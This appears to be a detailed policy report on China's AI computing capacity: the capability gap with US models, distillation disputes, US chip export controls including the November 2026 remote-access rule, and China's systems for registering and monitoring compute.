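The size of a developer's largest training run is also becoming a poorer guide to its strength. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text. They then improve it for particular kinds of work in post-training, often by letting it attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute will rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%. Generating these attempts is a form of inference, so parts of post-training may suit China's scattered data centres better than pre-training does.

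After training, chips determine how many people can use a model and how much work it can do for them. China processes 140 trillion tokens a day, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024, according to a National Data Administration figure in Fortune China (2026). It is tempting to work out from this how many chips are busy:

**140 × 10^12 tokens ÷ 24 hours ÷ 0.8 × 10^6 tokens per H100e-hour ≈ 7.3 million H100e**

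Converting the token count into computing capacity at the rate Corvino used in his estimate for ChinaTalk gives more than three times China's official stock. Most of the tokens must therefore need much less computing than he assumed, perhaps because models read them rather than write them, or because they come from small models. The token count shows that demand has grown enormously, but it can't be used to measure how much computing capacity that demand uses.

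### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. From the pattern of successes and failures, it estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task:

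**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))**

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on a scale where every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look only about two months behind, and they differ from CAISI's mainly because of the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on a mathematics competition, but 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of converting software from one programming language to another. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that it was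 running the model properly.

The mathematics scores also show how some sources can put the gap at only a few percent. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) cites a figure of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) gives around 3%. Two models that can answer nearly every question on a test will get nearly the same score, even if one is much better at harder work. Measuring the gap in months avoids this problem, but the result depends on how fast the leading models were improving at the time.

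The gap looks larger in cybersecurity. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). One of the tests measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

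It isn't clear whether the gap between Chinese and American models is growing. CAISI thinks it is. But the British institute found that leading Chinese models matched American ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV. That estimate appears to come from cyber tasks only. Epoch AI estimates an average gap of four months since January 2026, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country.

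The most recent evidence points to a wider gap. In late November 2026, the best Chinese model scored 47 on a widely used index and the best American model scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The company behind the index had recently changed its tests, so the gap isn't strictly comparable with earlier ones. The article also cites an Epoch AI estimate that a slightly older pair of models were six to seven months apart, and suggests the gap could grow to nine months.

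All these estimates use public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to them because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

A seven-month gap also doesn't mean that China will catch up in seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's. The published estimates measure the first. The time needed to catch up depends on future chips, talent and methods, and is much harder to estimate.

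### Why sixteen times the compute buys so few months

IFP estimates in the ChinaTalk article that the top American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, IFP thinks this gap alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead.

That may sound short for such a large advantage, but the leaders themselves are moving very quickly. Each year they train with more compute and also get more out of every operation. If these two gains multiply their effective compute by *g* each year, a laboratory with the same methods and a sixteenth of the compute is behind by:

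**months = 12 × log(16) ÷ log(g)**

Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year. If better algorithms add a factor of 2.5, *g* is 12.5 and the gap comes to 13 months, the same as IFP's figure. If they add a factor of six, *g* is 30 and the gap is about 10 months. (IFP may have used different inputs.)

The measured gap is about seven months, or nine with ChinaTalk's allowance for unreleased models. Other factors therefore save Chinese developers between one and six months, a range wide enough to fit very different explanations.

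IFP credits distillation with about 6.5 months. CNAS (2026) defines distillation as prompting one AI model and using its answers to train another. Many developers do this legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models, but the dispute is about companies that copy a rival's model without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese laboratories of extracting 16 million exchanges from its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of these, mostly on coding, to MiniMax. In September it described an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges. Several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that their progress came from distillation.

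IFP's estimate of 6.5 months is rough because it is based on little evidence beyond DeepSeek's published experiments. Chan accepts that Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale, but argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. He also points to Chinese research that American researchers recognise as original.

Much of that research is about efficiency. Chinese developers rely heavily on mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek has also found a way for a model to look back at only part of a long text, and Moonshot stores the weights of one of its models as 4-bit numbers. These methods make a model cheaper to run. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with the American model closest to it in price and ability, V4 Pro cost less on five of seven tests.

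Efficiency gains may do little to close the gap, though. Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, and American laboratories can apply them on far more chips. According to ChinaTalk, Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find better algorithms faster, because those with more compute can run more experiments.

Followers also save compute because they can go straight to the method that worked, without repeating the leader's failed experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release. Specialised training data also often become much cheaper after a few months, according to ChinaTalk.

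Open publication also helps Chinese developers because people who download a model run it on their own chips. A company can therefore have users worldwide even if it can't get enough chips to serve them all itself. Chan says Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Outsiders also improve the models. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that the best adapted versions of open models repeatedly match or beat the official releases, especially among small models. American developers benefit too. Meta trained its Muse Spark model partly on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Fortune.

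Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese developers copied open language-model projects more often around the time of major American policy changes. The increase was 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. This is consistent with chip controls pushing China towards open models but doesn't prove that they did, since Chinese policy already favoured open-source software.

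Giving models away leaves Chinese AI companies with less money for the next generation of chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

Recent changes could show how much distillation matters. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. Rivals can still learn from the actions a model visibly takes when it writes and tests code. If Chinese progress slowed sharply, it would support IFP's estimate. But the United States also tightened its rules on rented chips that autumn, and Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it has fewer advanced chips. A slowdown could therefore come from either less distillation or fewer chips.

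### Military use

Under China's official policy of military–civil fusion, the armed forces and civilian industry are supposed to share technology and resources. Military use of the national computing network would fit this policy, but the policy is evidence of what the government wants, not of which computers the armed forces actually use.

The evidence of military interest in AI is better. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack and defence. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* covers Chinese research on making smaller models from larger ones for military purposes. Neither source documents a military job on the national network. Corvino's estimate of China's computing demand is of limited help because it combines military systems with surveillance and industrial ones.

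A procurement record of a military unit renting card-hours from China Mobile or a local computing centre would be much stronger evidence that the military uses the shared network than a record of the unit buying its own servers. A server purchase would show military demand for AI computing, but would suggest that the unit didn't need the shared network. A fibre link between a base and a computing hub would be stronger evidence than a server purchase but weaker than a rental record, because the link could carry ordinary communications.

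Without such records, military access can only be inferred. The state controls the telecoms companies that run much of the network, and officials can use the monitoring platform to see where chips are idle, so the armed forces could very likely get capacity in an emergency. But in normal times they have good reason to keep secret work off machines that they would share with film studios and software start-ups.

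China's armed forces may not need much computing capacity. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and distillation can reduce the number further. A military laboratory can download a strong Chinese model and adapt it on its own servers without renting anything from the network. The size of the national stock of computing capacity is therefore a poor guide to how much AI the armed forces can use.

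## How export controls work against a state building its own supply

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly on the grounds that they could help China's armed forces and intelligence services. But a military laboratory needs fairly few chips to run a downloaded model, and export controls can do little to prevent that. The controls are more likely to limit how many large models Chinese companies train and how many customers those companies serve. Their effect increasingly depends on the chips China can make itself.

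### What the United States restricts

Exporters must apply for a licence from BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, to ship a controlled product. BIS normally refuses applications subject to a "presumption of denial", but it weighs those subject to "case-by-case review" individually and may approve them. The department also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that suppliers can't sell American technology to without a licence.

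The controls cover many goods made outside the United States. Under "foreign direct product" rules, a chip from a Taiwanese factory can fall under American law because the factory used American technology to make it. Almost every advanced chip is made with some American technology, so Washington can often block a sale between two foreign companies.

| What the US restricts | What China loses | How Chinese companies have coped |
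|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | The fastest Nvidia and AMD products | Slower legal models, smuggling |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | A part that every leading AI chip needs | Stockpiles, smuggling, early domestic production |
| Manufacturing equipment | The best machines for making processors and memory | Older machines, with more steps and lower yields |
| Foundry services | Foreign factories that would make Chinese designs | Orders through a shell company |
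| Remote access | Large numbers of rented chips abroad | Widespread renting until November 2026 |

A ban on finished chips would be much weaker without the other restrictions. Huawei showed this when it used a shell company to get TSMC to make its processors and bought the memory for them from Korea.

### How the rules measure a chip

American rules compare chips by their total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

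**TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per number**

The H100 does about 989.5 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so it gets the same score either way:

**989.5 × 16 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832**

TPP leaves out memory, so Nvidia's H200 has the same score as the H100 even though its larger, faster memory makes it better at running models. The measure also favours chips that can calculate with very short numbers. A B300 scores about 54,000, which is 3.4 times the H100's score, but its advantage in 16-bit arithmetic is smaller.

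### From the first controls to the H200

The October 2022 rules restricted chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that BIS underestimated how much developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. It also finds that BIS relied too heavily on connection speed, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale.

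In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the connection-speed test with one for performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area. It also restricted more manufacturing equipment and extended licence requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

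The December 2024 package added two foreign direct product rules and controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (*The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). It also put 140 more companies and organisations on the Entity List (CSIS, *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*). But for some items, companies had until 31 December to comply.

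That delay let China buy 7 million stacks of HBM from Samsung in the month before enforcement. They are enough for 875,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, or about 665,000 H100e, provided Huawei could get the processors. That is about as much computing power as Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

In January 2025 BIS tightened the rules for foundries and packaging companies and issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that it never enforced. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world "risks violating" American rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The warning gave foreign customers a reason to avoid Huawei's chips even if Huawei had some to export.

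The largest relaxation came after President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200. In January 2026, BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies easily, while AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of 20,919. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of 36,000 and doesn't qualify.

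Under the change published in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, the seller must certify that the exports won't delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American users. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s in the United States, for example, it could send China up to 300,000. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

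The new policy covers only users inside China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial for a Chinese company's data centre anywhere else, so the company has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Inner Mongolia than in Malaysia.

BIS expected only about 100 extra licence applications a year. By June 2026, five months after the change, H200 shipments had not begun. American licensing was one obstacle, and Beijing's restrictions on orders were another.

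### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy an H100 could still rent one in Malaysia. In 2023, BIS had restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but it hadn't made clear whether this included renting out the chips' computing power. BIS had earlier advised that cloud providers weren't exporting anything when they provided computing capacity.

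The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this when it took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the combined total processing performance of the chips they can use. The limit also applies to customers from Macau and 21 other places under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran.

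Suppliers must get information from a data centre on how it screens the customers who rent its chips, including whether those customers have Chinese owners. Under the rule, a supplier's knowledge includes being aware that something is very likely. If the data centre can't or won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

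The obligations continue after the chips are delivered. A data centre that later starts renting Chinese companies more computing power than the limit allows needs its own licence, even if it played no part in importing the chips. Centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case, but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS hasn't explained what factors it will consider, or what happens to a centre that applies but has no licence when the 90 days run out.

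An exception covers commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products and content, but not systems that generate new content. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS, and the customer may use the chips for nothing else. ByteDance could keep using rented chips to choose videos for TikTok users, but it couldn't run a chatbot on them when they were idle.

The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal there. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the chips and their recipients.

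That exemption doesn't apply to the data-centre rule. An American company such as Oracle can receive chips in Malaysia without a licence under the country rule, but it needs one if it rents more than 12 million TPP to ByteDance. This could matter a lot because ChinaTalk considers the site that Oracle and ByteDance developed in Johor the largest unknown in its count of rented chips.

A third part of the new rule concerns foundries, which since January 2025 have had to presume that certain advanced processors are controlled AI chips unless they have good evidence otherwise. The rule removes two ways of overcoming that presumption when the designer or its parent company is in China, the five added countries or various others, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This should make it harder to order chips through a shell company, as Huawei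 did at TSMC.

### What 12 million TPP can do

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' guide to the rule, converts the limit into numbers of chips:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would take over a year to do 10^25 operations, about half the training compute of GPT-4:

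**10^25 ÷ (758 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 33 million seconds, or about 13 months**

In 16-bit arithmetic, 223 B300s are equivalent to about 560 H100s and would take about 17 months to complete the training run. Training in 8-bit numbers could take less than seven months at the same utilisation.

A patient developer could still train a useful model below the limit. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4.2 × 10^24 operations. 757 H100s could do that many in just over five months. But a developer that spends a year on a training run would fall further behind, since leading developers increase their training compute about fivefold each year.

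The limit allows a fair amount of inference too. At the rate Corvino used for ChinaTalk, 757 H100s can produce about 14.5 billion tokens a day, enough for roughly 14 million casual chatbot users who each use 1,000 tokens. This assumes steady demand, so the real number would be lower.

The limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, but each unconnected data centre has its own limit. Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 unconnected centres, each just below the limit, to replace the H100e they rent abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates at about a million. Finding that many willing providers would be very hard.

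The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that centres that share their workloads count as one, even if only a digital connection joins them. It is less clear whether sites also count as one when a customer rents them from 20 unrelated providers and trains one model across them with a method like DiLoCo. Together, 20 sites with 757 H100s each could do 10^25 operations in about 19 days. BIS could argue that the customer had linked the sites, but each provider would see only its own part of the job.

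Chinese companies may also rent chips in American data centres, because the rule doesn't cover chips that have never left the country. This gap looks odd if the aim is to limit China's total computing power, though American authorities can monitor and shut down these data centres more easily than foreign ones.

### Doubts about BIS's authority

BIS now interprets the 2023 rule as already requiring a licence when a Chinese company uses more than half of a foreign data centre's computing power. Under this interpretation, some past rentals may have been illegal. BIS encourages companies that broke the requirement to report themselves, though some of them may have relied on its earlier advice.

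BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. It hasn't become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) argues that BIS apparently thought it needed the bill, and questions whether existing law supports the whole rule.

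BIS probably has stronger legal authority to restrict chip shipments than to tell a foreign company how to use chips it already has. If a court struck down only the restrictions on use, existing data centres could keep their Chinese customers but might struggle to get new chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. BIS still has to decide on the licences, so any such split could also affect how strictly it applies the rule.

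### What the record shows about Megaspeed

The allegation that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China remains unproven. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected its premises with Singaporean officials. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges in their joint statement about the case in November 2026, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

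On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed and six connected companies on the Entity List, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Commerce can list a company because of the risk it poses, so the listing isn't a finding that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with export controls.

Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to press reports collected in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Another of the blacklisted companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, reportedly belongs to Alibaba. Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and denies that Apex diverted restricted chips.

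Purchase records may not show whether chips were rented to Alibaba in Malaysia or sent to China. Most companies thought renting them was legal until November 2026, while sending them to China clearly wasn't. The strongest reported sign of diversion is that Nvidia could locate only about 86,000 of at least 136,000 chips. That doesn't show where the rest went, though chips that could report their own location might have.

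The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, so it probably had little direct effect on Megaspeed's supply of new Nvidia chips. It may do more to disrupt Megaspeed's remaining business, since Malaysia plans to tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

### China's response

China's commerce ministry objected on 17 November, before the rule took effect. It complained that the United States was interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead, but also asked for talks.

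Xi Jinping and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. China described the meeting as positive, and the two sides promised more cooperation on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing should negotiate hard with the friendlier parts of the administration and hold off on new rare-earth controls, because they would destroy the trade truce. China could also let its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States resume in late November, when the ban's suspension was due to expire.

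The rule was still in place in early December, apparently unchanged, according to two law firms' summaries, Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

### Sell or deny?

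IFP, an American think tank that opposes chip sales to China, argues that Chinese factories can't meet demand, so American chips add to China's total instead of replacing Chinese ones. Nvidia and other critics of the controls say that they guarantee Huawei a market. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to write software for Huawei's, and their spending funds Huawei's next designs.

IFP is right about the shortage in 2026. Huawei has plenty of customers even after raising its prices, and memory limits how many chips it can make. An H200 counts as one H100e, so a million H200s would provide more computing power than all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year (880,000 H100e). Even if Huawei made one fewer 910C for every H200 sold, China would still gain 0.24 H100e each time.

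The effect on Chinese models would be smaller. By the formula used earlier for the gap between American and Chinese laboratories, doubling the Chinese laboratories' compute would save them about two and a half to three months. A million H200s would raise China's June 2026 stock by about 45%, which would save less than two months if every laboratory got a proportional share. The leading laboratories would gain more if they got most of the chips, and all of them could serve more customers.

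Nvidia's argument is weak for a single year but harder to dismiss over several. Suppose Huawei's output doubles every year, roughly the pace in Epoch AI's optimistic case, and the United States sells China a million H200s in each of 2027 and 2028. The question is how far the competition sets Huawei back:

| Case | Huawei, 2027–28 | H200s | Total, millions of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales | 5.3 | 0 | 5.3 |
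| Sales, no delay to Huawei | 5.3 | 2 | 7.3 |
| Sales, six-month delay | 3.7 | 2 | 5.7 |
| Sales, one-year delay | 2.6 | 2 | 4.6 |

On these assumptions, H200 sales to China leave it with less computing power only if they delay Huawei by more than about eight months. A delay that long seems unlikely while Huawei is short of parts. When a developer buys an H200, that doesn't slow CXMT's work on memory or SMIC's on processors, and someone else will buy the Huawei chip it would have bought. The delay could become much longer once Chinese factories can make more AI chips than customers want at the going price, because lost orders would then reduce production.

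Software is a better reason to sell Nvidia's chips to China. Developers who keep using them have less reason to fix the problems with Huawei's chips, and DeepSeek's failed training run shows how serious those problems can be. But Huawei is trying to fix them by making its newer chips support the programming style that Nvidia's customers already use.

China's procurement rules weaken both arguments. If Beijing limits purchases, American licences will add fewer chips than IFP fears. But the rules also create much of the guaranteed market for Chinese chipmakers that Nvidia blames on American export restrictions. The draft plan for the national network would reserve 80% for domestic technology, and some provinces subsidise power only for centres that use Chinese chips. Nvidia can't compete for orders the state has reserved for Huawei, even if Washington allows the sales.

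China could also use a quota to reserve inference for domestic chips, giving Huawei steady orders, while letting ByteDance and Alibaba train on imported ones. Sales of American chips would then increase China's computing power without slowing Huawei much. IFP has a better argument than Nvidia as long as Beijing controls who may buy American chips. Nvidia's argument would become stronger if Beijing lifted its restrictions and private companies began to replace Huawei chips with American ones.

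### Why machines and memory matter more over time

A ban on finished chips hurts a country most when it imports most of its computing power. As China makes more of its own chips, the ban affects a smaller share of its supply, and controls on what its chip factories need affect a larger share.

Each Huawei 910C uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a million foreign stacks would let Huawei finish 125,000 more chips, with the combined computing power of 95,000 H100s. About 10.5 million stacks would add as much computing power as a million H200s. China has already acquired more than that, 13 million stacks, so allowing HBM exports could undo much of the effect of banning H200s.

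The effect could be much larger under SemiAnalysis's forecast, in which Huawei could make about 3.6 million H100e more in 2026 with unlimited memory than with Chinese memory alone. That difference is well above the official national total in June. The forecast may overstate what SMIC can make, but it helps explain why Beijing wants the memory controls relaxed.

Equipment matters because a production line adds chips to the national stock every year, while a chip adds to it only once. If each wafer provides enough working dies for five 910Cs, a line that processes 1,000 wafers a month can supply 60,000 910Cs a year, or about 46,000 H100e. Over five years, it can supply 228,000 H100e, as long as Huawei can get the memory.

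Equipment controls have made Chinese production slower and more expensive, but they haven't stopped it. The 2022 rules were supposed to keep China from making processors more advanced than the 14/16-nanometre generation. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, and SMIC has been adding capacity since. The controls also depend on allies, because Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the most important machines. The December 2024 controls therefore exempted countries with similar rules of their own.

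The United States has not always enforced its controls on Chinese factories as strictly as it could. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the US government had held off putting CXMT on the Entity List. A listing would make it harder for the company to buy American technology as it tries to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory. Before the Megaspeed case, the Commerce Department had not added any company to the list since October 2025.

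### Signs that the controls are losing force

Several changes would be good evidence that China was overcoming the controls:

- **Memory that works.** CXMT's yields are still far below SK Hynix's. Similar yields at high volume would remove much of the memory bottleneck.
- **Domestic parts inside the chips.** Teardowns of widely sold Huawei chips with both processors and high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories would show that Huawei no longer depended on its stockpiles.
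- **Falling prices.** If Huawei cut its prices while shipping more chips, supply would probably be catching up with demand.
- **Developers' choices.** A leading Chinese laboratory that trained its best model on Huawei chips, with Nvidia chips available, would be strong evidence that the gap had narrowed.
- **Continued renting abroad.** If Chinese companies still rent about as many foreign chips after February 2027, either BIS has granted a lot of licences or the new rule isn't working.

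The market share of Chinese chips is a poor guide to whether export controls are working. A Chinese ban on Nvidia purchases would raise Huawei's share at once, even if Huawei made no more chips. A good new Chinese model would also be weak evidence, because its developer may have trained it using rented chips or an American model's answers.

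## How governments keep count of computing capacity at home

A government can count the AI computing inside its borders in two ways. A hardware register lists chips or data centres, with their location, type and owner. A training-run register lists the models that developers have trained using more than a set number of operations. China has mostly built hardware registers, while the European Union and two American states impose duties on developers who carry out large training runs.

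### Chips and training runs

A list of chips gives an upper limit on how much training a country could do. But the entry for a data centre with 10,000 H100s is the same whether its chips are training a model, recommending videos or sitting idle. A list of training runs is closer to what most regulators care about, but it relies on developers to report their runs, so an official who has only that list can't tell whether any are missing.

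Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a government first finding out where the chips are and then checking what they have been used for. They write mainly about treaties, but say that many of the same methods would work for domestic rules. One of these is "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator records every job and shows that too few chip-hours remain for an undeclared training run.

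Suppose a data centre has 40,000 H100s. In a 30-day month they provide:

**40,000 chips × 720 hours = 28.8 million chip-hours**

If the records explain 27 million of these chip-hours, 1.8 million remain. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, so the centre can't have hosted a secret run of 10^25 operations that month. But four months with similar gaps would be enough. The records could also be false, so an inspector would have to test some of them, for instance by rerunning part of a declared job.

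### From paper forms to live data

China's 2023 action plan called for common identifiers for computing resources, a monitoring mechanism and better data collection from large data centres, according to MIIT's text. The first counts relied on companies' own reports. In January 2025 Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission, 上海市经济信息化委 (2025), passed on an MIIT order for companies to enter every computing centre with more than 100 standard racks in a national online register, and companies had a week to comply.

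A standard rack is a unit of 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts. That is enough to power 24 eight-chip H100 servers, not counting cooling. Those 192 chips would need more than four years to do 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. The register therefore covers many centres far too small to train a leading model, and it also covers centres with no AI chips.

In April 2025 the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration ran a national census of computing capacity. Shanghai sent its notice to telecoms operators, data-centre companies and cloud companies. They had to describe their facilities as of midnight on 31 March, including any under construction or planned. On the form, they had to report investment, computing capacity, the number of chips and the domestic share, how full the racks were and how much green power the site used. Companies had five days to return two stamped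 paper copies and a USB stick.

In January 2026, MIIT told all 31 provincial-level regions and "key" computing companies to supply data for the count automatically by the end of the year, in two batches, according to the state broadcaster. In September, MIIT announced that China had achieved what China Daily calls "integrated, coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide".

MIIT's announcement probably means that every province now sends it some data, which is far less than monitoring every AI chip in the country. The monitoring runs through a national platform that only ten provinces had joined by August 2025. Zhu (2025), in *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*, reported that all 31 were due to join by 2028. A week after the announcement, Xinhua said regional platforms were still being connected, although the national service platform had already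 collected billions of monitoring records. The National Data Administration's separate platform covered about 73% of intelligent computing capacity in March.

These parallel channels may also explain why MIIT and the data officials published different totals for June 2026. A company can appear in one count and not the other, or report to the two bodies on different dates.

### What an identifier records

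The identifiers that scheduling platforms use to find chips follow a national standard. Under MIIT's interconnection plan of May 2025, each identifier records a resource's owner, industry, location and type. The plan applies to "public" computing, which seems to mean capacity that outside customers can use. It aimed to connect the public capacity of leading companies by 2026 and nearly all public capacity by 2028. Chips that Alibaba keeps for its own models might therefore never get an identifier, though they should still appear in the census.

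The codes also make real-time monitoring possible. In MIIT's design for regional and industry nodes, gateways read the codes and collect information from data centres, trading platforms, scheduling systems and applications, which the regional nodes pass to a national node. Companies can build the marketplace and the scheduling software, but the local communications administration, which regulates telecoms, builds the identifier and monitoring systems.

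Private companies seem to have little choice about taking part in the basic count. Shanghai's census notice does not exempt them, and it makes each company responsible for its figures. The notice says errors will be traced, but it sets no fine for failing to reply. Joining a scheduling platform looks more like a commercial decision. In 2026 Shanghai invited suppliers to apply, and those that joined had to report the type and scale of their computing capacity in return for access to customers.

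### What one city collects

Xiamen, a port city in Fujian province, shows how much detail a platform can ask for. The technical manual for the city's platform, dated November 2025, tells computing centres to send a report every day. It includes:

- **Each card**, with its own number, brand, model, speed and the server that houses it.
- **Each customer**, with its name, official company number and industry.
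- **Each customer's daily use**, split between domestic and Nvidia chips.
- **Each customer's hourly load**, covering processors, memory, storage and network bandwidth.

There is also a channel for filing contracts, with a code for what the customer intends to use the computing for.

The manual distinguishes two measures that are often conflated in Chinese statistics. A centre's overall GPU "usage rate" is the share of its GPU capacity that it has rented out, so a centre that rents out half reports 50% even if its customers leave every chip idle. The hourly figures are supposed to show how busy the rented chips are. Neither measure shows what share of their peak arithmetic speed the chips reached, so officials would still have to guess how many operations a customer had done.

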